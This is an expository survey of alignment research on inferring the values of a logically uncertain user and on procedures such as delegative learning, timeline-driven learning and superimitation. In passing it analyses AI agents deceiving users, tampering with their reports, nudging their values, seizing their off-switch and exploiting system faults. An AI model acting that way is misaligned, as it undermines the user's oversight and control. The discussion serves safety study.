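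Suppose the agent thinks the user either likes money or dislikes it just as much, in which case winning $8 is worth −8 to her. It starts with odds of 99 to 1 that she likes money. If she knows the digit, she refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.018, if she likes money, and 0.982 if she dislikes it. One refusal cuts the odds to 1.8 to 1, and after a second refusal the agent is 97% sure that she dislikes winning. It might then start buying her tickets on digits that it knows are wrong.

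A better agent keeps the user's opinion about the digit separate from her utility. If she thinks the ticket is worth −1 in dollars, a refusal is slightly more likely from someone who likes money than from someone who doesn't, so it raises the odds. The agent may also be unsure whether she has computed the digit. The table gives the results for one refusal:

| What the agent assumes | Chance of refusal if she likes money | Chance of refusal if she dislikes it | Odds that she likes money |
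|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the digit | 0.018 | 0.982 | 1.8 to 1 |
| She gives it a probability of 1/10 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 163 to 1 |
| Each of these is equally likely | 0.320 | 0.680 | 47 to 1 |

In the last row, the agent treats her ignorance as the main explanation. Its probability that she hasn't computed the digit rises from 50% to about 96%.

### Many opinions and values fit the same behaviour

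The separated model works here because the agent started with sensible probabilities for the user's opinions and values. Her choices alone would not have been enough. Suppose she would pay at most $1 for the ticket. Let q be her probability that the digit is 7, and let w be how much she values a dollar won this way relative to an ordinary dollar. She buys the ticket when its price is below q × w × 10, so the agent learns only that q × w = 0.1. She may think the digit has a 0.1 probability of being 7 and value the winnings fully, or she may know that it is 7 but dislike gambling so much that a dollar won is worth ten cents to her.

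The agent could show her the calculation. If she then offers to pay almost $10, the natural explanation for her earlier refusal is that she didn't know the digit. This assumes that learning the digit didn't change how she feels about winnings, which seems safe enough. But the agent can't always run this test. If the user turns down a bet that a random program will press the button, and the program never halts, there may be no calculation or proof that would settle the question for her.

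Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her mistakes and biases, and would also contain her opinions about digits of π. Even if the agent knows what she would do in every situation, every reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

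Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the agent follows, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that it can't rule out as the user's.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward function together, and they find that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

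- The user wants nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward.
- She gets a reward of 1 for each thing she actually does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The rewards in the previous pair become negative, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can build each of these from a description of her behaviour. Any other pair that fits also yields her behaviour through a short program, so it can't be much simpler. (This assumes a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.)

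The same method turns a sensible explanation into its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the true pair of planner and reward function, and have the planner reverse it again before using it, the behaviour stays the same and the description grows by only a few symbols. The new pair describes a user who wants money but doesn't know the digit as one who hates money and is systematically bad at avoiding it.

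Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with evidence about how complicated human irrationality is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of a person would have to include such details. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and change their minds when someone argues with them.

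One critic replied that simplicity might be enough, since a similar argument would apply to physics. Any history of the universe is compatible with laws that fix every event regardless of the starting conditions, yet physicists can separate laws from starting conditions. If a planner and a reward function really produce the user's behaviour, the shortest description of that behaviour might include both. A commenter doubted that people have such a reward function in their heads. If they don't, the simplest way to predict them might not involve planners and rewards at all, and simplicity would be little help in choosing between planner-reward pairs.

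The reply is more convincing against the absurd pairs than against the reversed one. If the reversal adds three bits to the description, a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit favours the sensible version by only 8 to 1, and observing her behaviour cannot improve those odds.

The agent therefore needs some assumptions that it can't get from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and infer that people must share some, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* favours assuming that people use their limited time and mental effort fairly efficiently. This assumption could explain many biases at once, whereas a long list of known biases might leave out an important one. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a similar idea promising in theory but extremely difficult in practice.

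### A rational user with limited computing power

In an early proposal, Kosoy assumed that a user acts rationally by her own standards, and that her apparent irrationality comes from limited computing power and an odd logical prior. This prior gives some probability to impossible worlds, such as one in which a digit of π has the wrong value. The user's utility function also covers these worlds, because she has to decide what to do before she can rule them out.

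The agent looks for utility functions under which the user's policy is optimal, given her prior. Usually many functions qualify, and they form a cone, since multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change which policy is optimal. Kosoy suggests choosing a point well inside the cone, such as its centre. This excludes the utility function that gives every outcome the same value, which would make any behaviour optimal. The cone generally narrows as the user faces more complex situations, which improves the estimate. The agent then keeps only the part of the chosen function that concerns possible worlds.

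Kosoy's example is a patient who chooses between conventional medicine and a homeopathic pill. A controlled trial will favour whichever treatment works, but the patient hasn't worked this out. He starts with a 90% probability that homeopathy works. When he has no time to think, he treats the trial as irrelevant and takes the homeopathic pill. When he has time, he realises that the trial shows which treatment works, and if it favours conventional medicine, he takes that instead.

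If the user is usually in a hurry, he mostly takes homeopathic pills, but he switches to conventional medicine after thinking. A wish to take whatever works explains both choices, while a liking for the pills would not explain the switch, so the agent should give him conventional medicine. In the digit bet, the agent would similarly look for cases in which the user had time to compute a digit before betting on it.

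What the agent can recover depends on strong assumptions:

- The user's choices are optimal under her own prior, which rules out the reversed planner.
- Her prior gives some probability to everything that can really happen.
- The agent can learn about, or model, situations in which she thinks for long enough to correct her mistakes.

The agent must also estimate the user's prior and utility function together. If it may choose any prior, it can explain away almost any choice the user makes as a miscalculation. Kosoy acknowledged this danger of overfitting and had no conclusive argument that it could be avoided, but expected that the right formalism would strike a balance.

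Christiano objected that the proposal assumes too much rationality, and asked what it would do with a committee whose members have different aims. Kosoy showed that if the members cooperate efficiently, the committee acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, which the agent can infer. But real committees are rarely efficient, and Christiano didn't see how the agent could recover the compromise such a committee would eventually reach, except by predicting its deliberation. Kosoy answered that an imperfect committee is no different in principle from an imperfect person, and that her model covers both by treating what they haven't yet worked out as logical uncertainty.

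Kosoy and Christiano also disagreed about how to build such a system. Kosoy proposed training it on artificial agents with known utility functions, then applying it to people. Christiano replied that these agents and their surroundings would have to be about as complex as people in the real world, and that developers will probably have powerful AI before they can simulate anything that complex. Kosoy thought the artificial agents need only be as complex as the system's own models of people. Christiano countered that a system can recognise abilities it couldn't imitate. For example, it might recognise that people can solve a Sudoku puzzle but be unable to solve one the way a person would.

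### A user whose preferences legitimately change

In Kosoy's model, the user has one utility function from the start and gradually discovers what it implies. Demski finds it hard to picture himself as having such a function. He thinks of himself as having preferences now, which he can partly observe, and as changing them over time in ways he mostly endorses.

Demski therefore argues that simple models of assistance should treat the user as a radical probabilist, whose opinions can change through thought alone. He claims that this model describes people's uncertainty about their own values much better than the usual one does, though not that people fit it perfectly. He adds that people tend to correct their most glaring irrationalities eventually, as a logical inductor does.

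The change of model affects what the agent learns. Suppose the conservation user values the otters' return at 32 one week and at 36 the next. An agent that assumes a fixed utility function and random errors might average the two and use 34. Under Demski's model, the earlier figure was a reasonable opinion at the time, but the later one replaces it, so the agent should use 36.

Letting preferences change makes identification harder, because a change of mind can explain almost any pair of choices. The model still rules out some patterns, since changes in a reasonable opinion shouldn't be predictable. If the user values otters 4 points more every Saturday, after watching a nature programme, and returns to her old view every Monday, an agent could predict both changes and would have grounds to treat the Saturday figure as a passing mood. A single change from 32 to 36 would not give it those grounds,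 even if a misleading film caused the change. Demski offers no procedure for learning such a user's values, and no theorem about how well an agent could learn them.

Kosoy, who finds a fixed utility function easier to picture, makes an exception for inconsistency about time. For example, many people would take $10 today over $11 tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if both payments were a year away. She supports exploring models with more kinds of inconsistency, but thinks it is debatable how much freedom they need.

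### A user who cannot rank every option

Benavoli and colleagues allow the user to have two or more utility functions at once. She may find two options incomparable because each is better by a different function. When she chooses from a list, she can select several options instead of one. They consider two rules for which options she selects, and for gambles these rules coincide with maximality and E-admissibility.

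Suppose a user cares about both otters and beetles. Project X scores 10 for otters and 2 for beetles, and project Y scores 4 and 6. If she has to choose, she might combine the scores, with a weight of v for otters and 1 − v for beetles. X wins if 6v is greater than 4(1 − v), that is, if v is above 0.4. But she may not use the same weight every time. If v is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks X about 84% of the time.

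An agent that assumes the user has a single utility function sees her contradict herself and concludes that she makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove this for weights that vary only a little. By their earlier result, an agent that is certain of its estimate would then never defer to her, even though she has made no mistake. They point out that developers usually collect preferences for training language models by asking people to pick one of two answers, without letting them say that the answers are incomparable.

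If the user can report that two options are incomparable, deferring to her is again never worse than acting alone by every standard at once. This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single utility function, where deferring was always a best choice for an uncertain agent facing an error-free user. With several utility functions, deferring and acting may be incomparable, so the guarantee doesn't require the agent to defer. Benavoli and colleagues expect that it would defer more often in practice, because several utility functions are harder to learn than one. In a demonstration with two hidden functions, their method recovered the pattern of both from 100 choices among 60 options.

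For a logically uncertain user, the agent also has to find out why she can't compare two options. She may be unable to choose between the wetland and the forest because nobody has finished running a model that would settle the question. Or she may not know how many beetles an otter is worth, which more calculation would not settle. An agent that recorded both cases as conflicts between values would fail to resolve the first for her when it might be able to.

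Some users also have demands that no amount of anything else can outweigh. Such preferences are non-Archimedean and violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's third axiom. Benavoli and colleagues apply this idea to shutdown instructions. They want an agent that shuts down when the user says so, doesn't shut itself down otherwise, and is good at its tasks. They also assume that the user's preferences about tasks don't depend on her preferences about shutdown, so her utility is the sum of a task utility and a shutdown utility.

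The designer could add a bonus for following the shutdown instruction. If each task is worth up to 10, a bonus of 11 outweighs one task but not always two. No finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks, and an infinite one would make all obedient plans equally good, so the agent would have no reason to do its tasks well.

Benavoli and colleagues use a lexicographic utility, which gives each plan one number for obedience and one for the tasks, and compares the task numbers only if the obedience numbers are equal. A plan worth (1, 2) beats one worth (0, 1,000), and (1, 5) beats (1, 2). They would build the obedience number into the agent and have it learn only the task number from the user's choices. If the data left out what the user had told the agent to do, the agent might learn a general preference for shutdown or for staying on, whichever was more common in the data.

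Absolute priorities are difficult to apply because almost every action carries some risk. Benavoli and colleagues note that an agent giving "do not kill" absolute priority might refuse to drive anywhere, because any drive could cause a fatal accident. They consider the shutdown instruction easier to handle because its meaning is clear and designers can prepare for its consequences. They leave open how to implement the idea in a real system.

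A lexicographic utility could also represent a user who wants above all for someone to press the button some day, but who cares how good each day is too. But an agent that was certain it would press the button later would still put off pressing it.

### Whose opinion the agent should use

Benavoli and colleagues' agent learns one number for how much the user likes each option, without dividing it into probabilities and utilities. In the digit bet, it would correctly learn that the user doesn't want the ticket, without concluding that she dislikes winning. But it would not help her, because its knowledge of the digit would make no difference. Garber and colleagues object that the guarantees for assistance games fail when the user and the agent have different beliefs. Benavoli and colleagues accept that this is a problem and leave it for future work.

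For a fact such as a digit of π, the agent should use its own probability and the user's utility. The user wants to win money, and her 1/10 was only a substitute for a calculation she hadn't done. She would accept the agent's probability if she saw the calculation. When the agent has only an estimate, its advantage is smaller, and the user may know something it doesn't. For example, an ecologist's guess about the wetland is evidence about what the model would show, so the agent should take it into account.

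This answer can give the agent a reason not to ask the user before buying. The ticket is worth a net $8, so an agent that knows the digit gains $8 by buying it. If it asks first without giving a reason, the user accepts with a probability of only 0.378, so asking is worth about $3. An agent that therefore bought without asking would look, from the outside, just like one that ignores what she wants. But if it shows her the calculation first, she accepts with a probability of 0.982, and asking is worth about $7.86. Letting her decide then costs only 14 cents on average and provides a chance to catch an error in the agent's model of her.

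In the discussion of Kosoy's early proposal, someone asked how it would handle aliens whose values depend on unsolved philosophical problems. Kosoy imagined aliens who hold red cubes sacred and blue eggs abhorrent but disagree about blue cubes. In her view, if they would decide after enough thought that blue cubes are sacred too, an agent that can predict this should value blue cubes now. This treats their eventual conclusion much like a digit of π that they haven't yet computed.

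The comparison with a digit holds only in part. The definition of π fixes the digit no matter who calculates it, but the user's eventual view about beetles may depend on how she deliberates. Unlike a calculation, the agent's prediction of that view is something she can check only by doing the thinking herself. The agent should therefore treat its prediction as an uncertain estimate and should not substitute its own opinion about beetles.

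A user who knows she is uncertain may already have a way of handling it. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.7 to the view that an otter is worth five beetles and 0.3 to the view that it is worth one. If she acts on the average, 3.8, the agent can do the same for the same reason. One commenter suggested that an agent that found a new moral argument could pass it on to her and see what she did. He thought the real difficulty would arise if she handled her uncertainty badly, because the agent should not copy her average then. Passing on arguments also gives the agent some control over her answer. If it tells her only the arguments in favour of otters, she may reach a conclusion she would have rejected after hearing the rest, even if each argument is sound. Checking those arguments for errors, as she could check a proof about π, would not reveal the omission.

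## Procedures for acting on such a user's behalf

An agent that can only estimate its user's eventual view has to decide when to act on the estimate and when to leave the decision to her. Researchers have proposed several procedures for this, and one case shows how they differ. Suppose the conservation assistant could permanently drain a small marsh, which would lose the region 10 otters and make room for 40 rare beetles. By the user's values, draining is right if an otter is worth fewer than four beetles. In January she said an otter was worth five, in March three and in June four and a half. Each answer came from further thought, and she is still considering the question.

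### Delegating risky actions

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent chooses in each round whether to act itself or delegate to the user, and it delegates whenever an action might be a trap. The user then acts, and the agent sees what she did and what happened next. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound for an agent of this kind.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both how the environment works and how the user behaves in it. It divides time into blocks. At the start of each block it draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and plans as if that hypothesis were true. Before each action it makes a check:

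- If every hypothesis still on the list gives the user some chance of taking that action in this situation, the agent takes it.
- Otherwise, it delegates.

It also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

The check works because Kosoy assumes that in every situation the user takes only actions that do no lasting damage to what she can still achieve, and that she takes one of the best long-term actions with probability above some ε. Any action she might take is therefore safe.

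Suppose the assistant is considering opening a sluice gate. Under one hypothesis, opening it is best, and the user does so one time in ten. Under the other, opening it would permanently ruin the river, and she never does. The two hypotheses start out equally likely, so the assistant delegates the decision to her. If she opens the gate, the second hypothesis is refuted, and the assistant can open it itself from then on. If she hasn't opened it after 30 delegations, the first hypothesis has a probability of about 0.04. An assistant that discards hypotheses with a probability below 0.05 will have dropped it and will leave the gate shut.

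Let γ be the factor by which the agent discounts each later round, and let regret be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When γ is close enough to 1, the regret under every hypothesis on the list satisfies

Reg < C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

Here N is the number of hypotheses, A is the number of actions, t measures how bad a repairable mistake can be, and C is a constant. If γ is 0.9999, the agent cares about roughly the next 10,000 rounds, and the last factor is 0.1. Lowering that factor to 0.01 requires an agent that cares about 100 million rounds. Over the same range, Kosoy's bound on the number of delegations rises only about tenfold, so the agent acts alone in a growing share of rounds.

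The agent can also outperform the user. For example, if every available action were safe, a user who chose at random would satisfy the assumption, and the agent would still learn which actions were best.

The theorem covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer has to fix γ in advance. It also assumes that all the hypotheses share one reward function, which is a more serious restriction here because the agent learns about the world and the user's behaviour but not about what she values.

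In the marsh case, whether draining is a trap depends on those values. If the agent delegates in March, when the user thinks an otter is worth three beetles, she may drain the marsh. If she does, and would later have settled on five, she has done permanent damage by her own standards, and Kosoy's assumption was false. The agent would also conclude that draining marshes is safe, and might drain others. The assumption holds for a user cautious enough to leave the marsh alone while she is undecided, provided that waiting isn't also a trap.

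More recent theorems also depend on the user being predictable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The agent's score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. In general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. An agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless.

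*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this approach to agents that also pursue rewards, in environments with infinitely many states. It assumes that advice about one state carries over to similar ones. The agent's average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking for help then both go to zero. But the total shortfall, or regret, over T rounds grows like T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions along which states vary. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall after a million rounds is about 0.03 with one dimension and 0.53 with ten. The benchmark is also lower than Kosoy's, since the agent only has to approach the mentor's performance.

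To apply this result to a user who is still deliberating, a designer would have to treat how long she has thought as part of the state. Her June answer would then be a good guide in July only if another month of thought rarely changed her answer much.

### Using the user's own forecasts

In 2021 Kosoy proposed the Hippocratic principle: an AI shouldn't make things worse, by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had acted alone. Her formal version measures how far the agent falls short of the unaided user in each possible world, and requires the average to be tiny. A world in which the agent does better counts as zero, so gains in one world can't make up for losses in another.

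Timeline-driven learning is Vanessa Kosoy's example of a procedure that satisfies the principle. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, explains it in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021). The user and the agent share one means of acting, such as a keyboard. As the user works on a task, she reports at every step how likely she would be to succeed or fail by various dates if she carried on alone. The agent learns to predict what she would do next and how her reports would change afterwards.

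One commenter described the user in this scheme as an oracle for expected utility, because the agent takes its valuations from her reports and never has to compute her utility function. For the button user, the task would be to get the button pressed on some day, and she would report how likely that was.

An agent that simply maximised the user's later optimism might deceive her or tamper with the reports. Kosoy guards against this with quantilization, in which the agent chooses at random from the better part of what the user might have done herself. Suppose there is at most a 1% chance that her own next hour of work would end in disaster or a corrupted report. The agent draws five samples of what she might do in that hour and carries out the one it expects to lead to the best report. The bad outcome is then at most five times as likely, so its probability is at most 5%.

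The agent then compares this risk with the benefit. Suppose the user would succeed 30% of the time alone, and the agent's choice would raise this to 40% if nothing went wrong. The overall chance of success is at least 0.95 × 0.40 = 38%, so the agent takes over for the hour. If its choice would raise her chance only to 31%, the lower bound would be about 29.5%, which is less than 30%, so the agent would delegate.

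The agent works in short steps because a user with a hard task may expect to fail eventually but seldom expects to fail within the hour. At the end of the hour she is probably still a reliable judge, and the agent can repeat the procedure. When a commenter worried that many small steps could add up to a plan of the agent's own, Kosoy replied that in each step the agent aims only at the user's evaluation at the end of that step. Kosoy expects such an agent to play chess much better than the user but worse than a program without the restriction.

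The argument assumes that the user judges short-term dangers accurately and that the agent can predict her well. Kosoy considers this weaker than the assumption in delegative reinforcement learning, because it allows the user to sometimes fall into traps. Kosoy offers the procedure as evidence that an agent can satisfy the principle, not as the best way to do so.

The safeguard relies on corruption being rare, but a user who is still deliberating changes her mind often. Suppose a morning's reading has a 30% chance of making her care less about otters, after which she would rate her prospects much higher. If the agent has five samples to choose from, the probability that at least one includes this change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. She might have accepted the change if it had come about by itself, but here the agent has made it likely because she would then be easier to satisfy.

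The principle also compares the agent only with the user acting alone. If she would put off pressing the button forever while reporting a 97% chance that it will eventually be pressed, an agent that waits with her does no worse.

### Finding the user among the world's programs

Kosoy's most ambitious proposal would have the agent work out for itself who its user is and what she values. She first called it PreDCA, then Physicalist Superimitation, and has since renamed it Computational Superimitation. It builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which provides a test for which programs the world is running. As *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets it out, the agent would take these steps for each of its hypotheses about the world:

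1. Find all the agents among the programs that the world runs.
2. Pick out the user, and discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
3. Infer her utility function.

It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility, using each hypothesis's own user to value outcomes under that hypothesis.

To decide what counts as an agent, Kosoy scores a program by how well it pursues some simple goal. For a utility function U, the score is roughly

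−log₂(share of random policies that do at least as well by U) − K(U)

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. Random policies come from random programs, so simple policies turn up more often.

Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe a user's policy, and consider three functions that might represent her values:

| Candidate utility function | Bits to describe it | Share of random policies that do as well | Score |
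|---|---|---|---|
| Do exactly what she does | 100 | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ | 0 |
| Keep the otters alive | 30 | 1 in 2⁷⁰ | 40 |
| Get rid of the otters | 30 | Nearly all | −30 |

The sensible explanation therefore scores higher than the empty and reversed ones from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the score is based on the assumption that agents are good at getting what they want. The result also depends on how random policies are chosen. If every sequence of actions were equally likely, a user who lived long enough would seem to value nothing except behaving like her own brain.

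Kosoy acknowledges that the agent can probably infer a utility function exactly only for a user who already acts optimally, and nobody could improve on what she does. Most people pursue their values imperfectly, so errors in the inferred function might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more competently. Kosoy proposes making up for these errors by giving the AI an advantage, such as a faster computer. In the conservation case, the AI might be able to run a model that the user can't.

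The AI must distinguish its user from the many other agents in the world. Early versions of the proposal looked for anything that could have prevented the AI from existing, which includes the person who switched it on, but also a cat that could have gnawed through the cable and distant aliens who could have invaded. Kosoy would narrow the search by having the AI start up in a room with the user, where each can observe the other. This creates a short causal loop between them that the AI shares with no other agent. She warns that the room must contain nothing else that the test would count as an agent. The AI would also infer values only from the user as she was before it began to influence her, so it would gain nothing by changing her.

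A subtler danger comes from the hypothesis that the AI is in a simulation whose makers want to influence it. An AI that describes the world from its own viewpoint may find this hypothesis much more likely than the user does, because simulators have more reason to reproduce a powerful AI's experience than the user's. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents with similar priors and shared evidence will reach similar beliefs. Anyone simulating what the AI sees would also have to simulate the user it is watching, so the user should find the hypothesis about as likely as the AI does.

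This argument has gaps. A crude copy of the user might be enough to fool the AI, although Kosoy suggests the test could be made to detect crude copies too. She also says it is unclear whether people are physicalist agents in the required sense.

The AI should maximise the user's utility according to her initial beliefs, and then learn things she hasn't. In the digit bet, it would start from her probability of 1/10 and then compute the digit.

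Superimitation has no separate rule for deferring. The AI would ask the user a question only when it expected the answer to be worth the trouble. In the marsh case, it could take account of her later thinking without being able to influence it, because the program it identifies as the user also determines how she would respond to new arguments. But the AI looks for a single utility function, so it might treat her three answers as imperfect attempts to apply one exchange rate. If it inferred a rate of 3.9, it would drain the marsh. Kosoy, who prefers to start with the simplest model, suggests that a person's selves at different times might in effect cooperate as one agent.

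### Repeated clarification

Cole Wyeth doubts that designers should aim directly at a user's values. In the discussion under *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), he says the closest thing he has to a plan is a system that avoids doing too much damage while repeatedly asking for clarification of its goals, and that approaches the user's values in the limit. One reason for his doubt is that theorems about AIXI apply to real systems only approximately, and he thinks the error would probably spoil an attempt to get someone's values right. He also doubts that designers could recognise the right interpretation of those values in advance.

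If a user's values are limit-computable, her view may change finitely many times before it settles. An assistant can act for her by making only reversible choices and asking for her current view every month. If she changes her mind six times and then settles, the assistant acts on an outdated view for at most six months in total, and it doesn't need to detect that the sixth change was the last.

But the user's answers help only if the agent leaves her free to give them. AIXI Labs, a research organisation that Wyeth helped to start, describes the central problem as teaching an agent to act competently on people's behalf without the agent corrupting the teaching. It plans to develop cautious variants of AIXI, drawing on work by Michael Cohen. Wyeth also mentions pessimism about ambiguous situations and training on short-term feedback alone as features designers might try to build in.

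A commenter on the organisation's announcement objected to starting from AIXI. People use rewards to tell a learner what they want, but AIXI treats the reward itself as the goal and has no reason to work out what its teachers meant. The commenter thought the problem was structured more like an assistance game. Wyeth objects that assistance games treat the user as a basic part of the model. In practice the agent may be connected only to a computer terminal, and one would then have to explain what it means for a terminal in the physical world to have a utility function.

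Kosoy is pessimistic about basing safety on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction. She finds the concept unnatural and hard to define precisely, and has asked why a design flaw that gave an agent the wrong goals would leave its corrigibility intact. In her view, one has to say which parts of the design are reliable, and the Hippocratic principle does this by assuming reliable information about the user. Wyeth's plan doesn't yet specify these parts, or how much damage is too much.

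### Irreversible action under unfinished deliberation

An agent that follows Wyeth's plan would leave the marsh alone and keep asking the user. If it must wait for a final answer, it will never drain the marsh, because it can't recognise a final answer even when it has one. Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. If builders are about to destroy the beetles' present home, the beetles may die out while the user thinks.

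The agent can instead compare the likely gain from more thought with the loss from delay. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the user eventually deciding that an otter is worth three beetles, and 0.4 to her deciding on five. Draining gains the equivalent of 10 beetles in the first case and loses 10 in the second, so draining now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 beetles.

Now suppose that after another year of thought, her opinion has an 80% chance of matching her eventual view. If the agent waits and drains the marsh only if she then says three, the result is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, before the cost of waiting. If a second year would raise the 80% to 85%, waiting two years would be worth 4.5. With a cost of one beetle per year, the three plans compare as follows:

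| Plan | Value before delay | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain now | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wait one year, then follow her opinion | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Wait two years, then follow her opinion | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The agent should wait a year before acting, although the user's opinion will still have a one-in-five chance of being wrong by her own eventual standard. Keeping the beetles in captivity for a year would be better still if it protected them and cost less than a year's delay.

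The 80% figure is the weak point, because neither limit-computability nor logical induction supplies an error bound for a single question like this one. The agent can look at how often the user has changed her mind on smaller, reversible matters. If she reversed 10 of 50 such opinions within a year, a figure near 80% is reasonable. But there is only one marsh, and she may think differently about it than about where to put a fence.

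Using a credal set doesn't avoid the difficulty. Suppose the agent knows only that an otter is worth between three and five beetles, and it chooses by maximin. Measured in beetles, keeping the otters is worth between 30 and 50 and draining the marsh is worth 40, so the agent drains it. Measured in otters, keeping them is worth 10 and draining is worth between 8 and 13.3, so the agent keeps the otters. The rule gives opposite answers depending on the unit, and the user's opinions don't determine which unit to use.

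Superimitation would in principle weigh delay against further thought, if it treated the user's changes of mind as progress towards a fixed utility function. Delegative reinforcement learning leaves the decision to her. Under timeline-driven learning, the agent can drain the marsh, but the probability that it does so is at most a few times the probability that she would have done so herself. The agent could also ask her for a stopping rule, such as "act once I have held the same view for a year". She might revise the rule later, but she can choose it before she knows which option it will lead to.

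### Byrnes's objections and the state of the work

Kosoy first states precisely what a safe agent should achieve, then looks for algorithms that provably achieve it. Byrnes supports this work but doubts that it can avoid the hardest problems. He first questions a kind of argument that seems too easy to him. An agent that seized control of its own off-switch would do badly by the stated criterion, so a proof that an agent does well would show that it won't seize the switch, without any study of why agents might want to. Kosoy replied by comparing this to cryptography, where a proof can rule out every possible attack, though such proofs take a lot of work to find and depend on mathematical assumptions that cryptographers can't prove.

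The comparison with cryptography supports proofs in general, but it shows how much they depend on their assumptions. Cryptographers can test their assumptions by trying to break them, whereas the assumption that a user never enters a trap is hard to test safely. The marsh example shows how an ordinary change of mind can make that assumption false.

Byrnes also argues that a capable learner can't just update probabilities over a fixed list of hypotheses. To predict whether a user's new idea for an essay will work out, timeline-driven learning would need an AI that could have had the idea itself. Byrnes thinks this requires the AI to try out lines of thought, set itself subgoals and learn which kinds of thinking are useful. A system like that might seize control of its off-switch because staying on would help it think. He thinks nobody could prove a regret bound for such a system without first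 dealing with this danger directly.

Kosoy agreed that an AI has to learn how to think, and said that her work on agents that choose which programs to run is an attempt to formalise this. Her criteria don't assume a particular algorithm, she said, and any reasonable learning algorithm should satisfy a regret bound for some natural prior. On her account, the danger Byrnes describes would appear as hostile hypotheses in that prior. The theory can therefore represent the danger, but superimitation's defence against such hypotheses is still a conjecture.

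The proofs also don't cover anything the agent does outside its intended output, such as exploiting a fault in its operating system. Kosoy has suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow.

None of the four procedures appears to have a working implementation that serves a real user. Delegative reinforcement learning is the most developed, with an explicit algorithm and a proof, but Kosoy's paper reports no experiments. Timeline-driven learning is a sketch with a proof outline. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls superimitation an informal model; a simplified mathematical version would come next, and a real system only much later. AIXI Labs has announced plans to build prototypes of its cautious agents and test them on systems based on language models, but its announcement reports no results.
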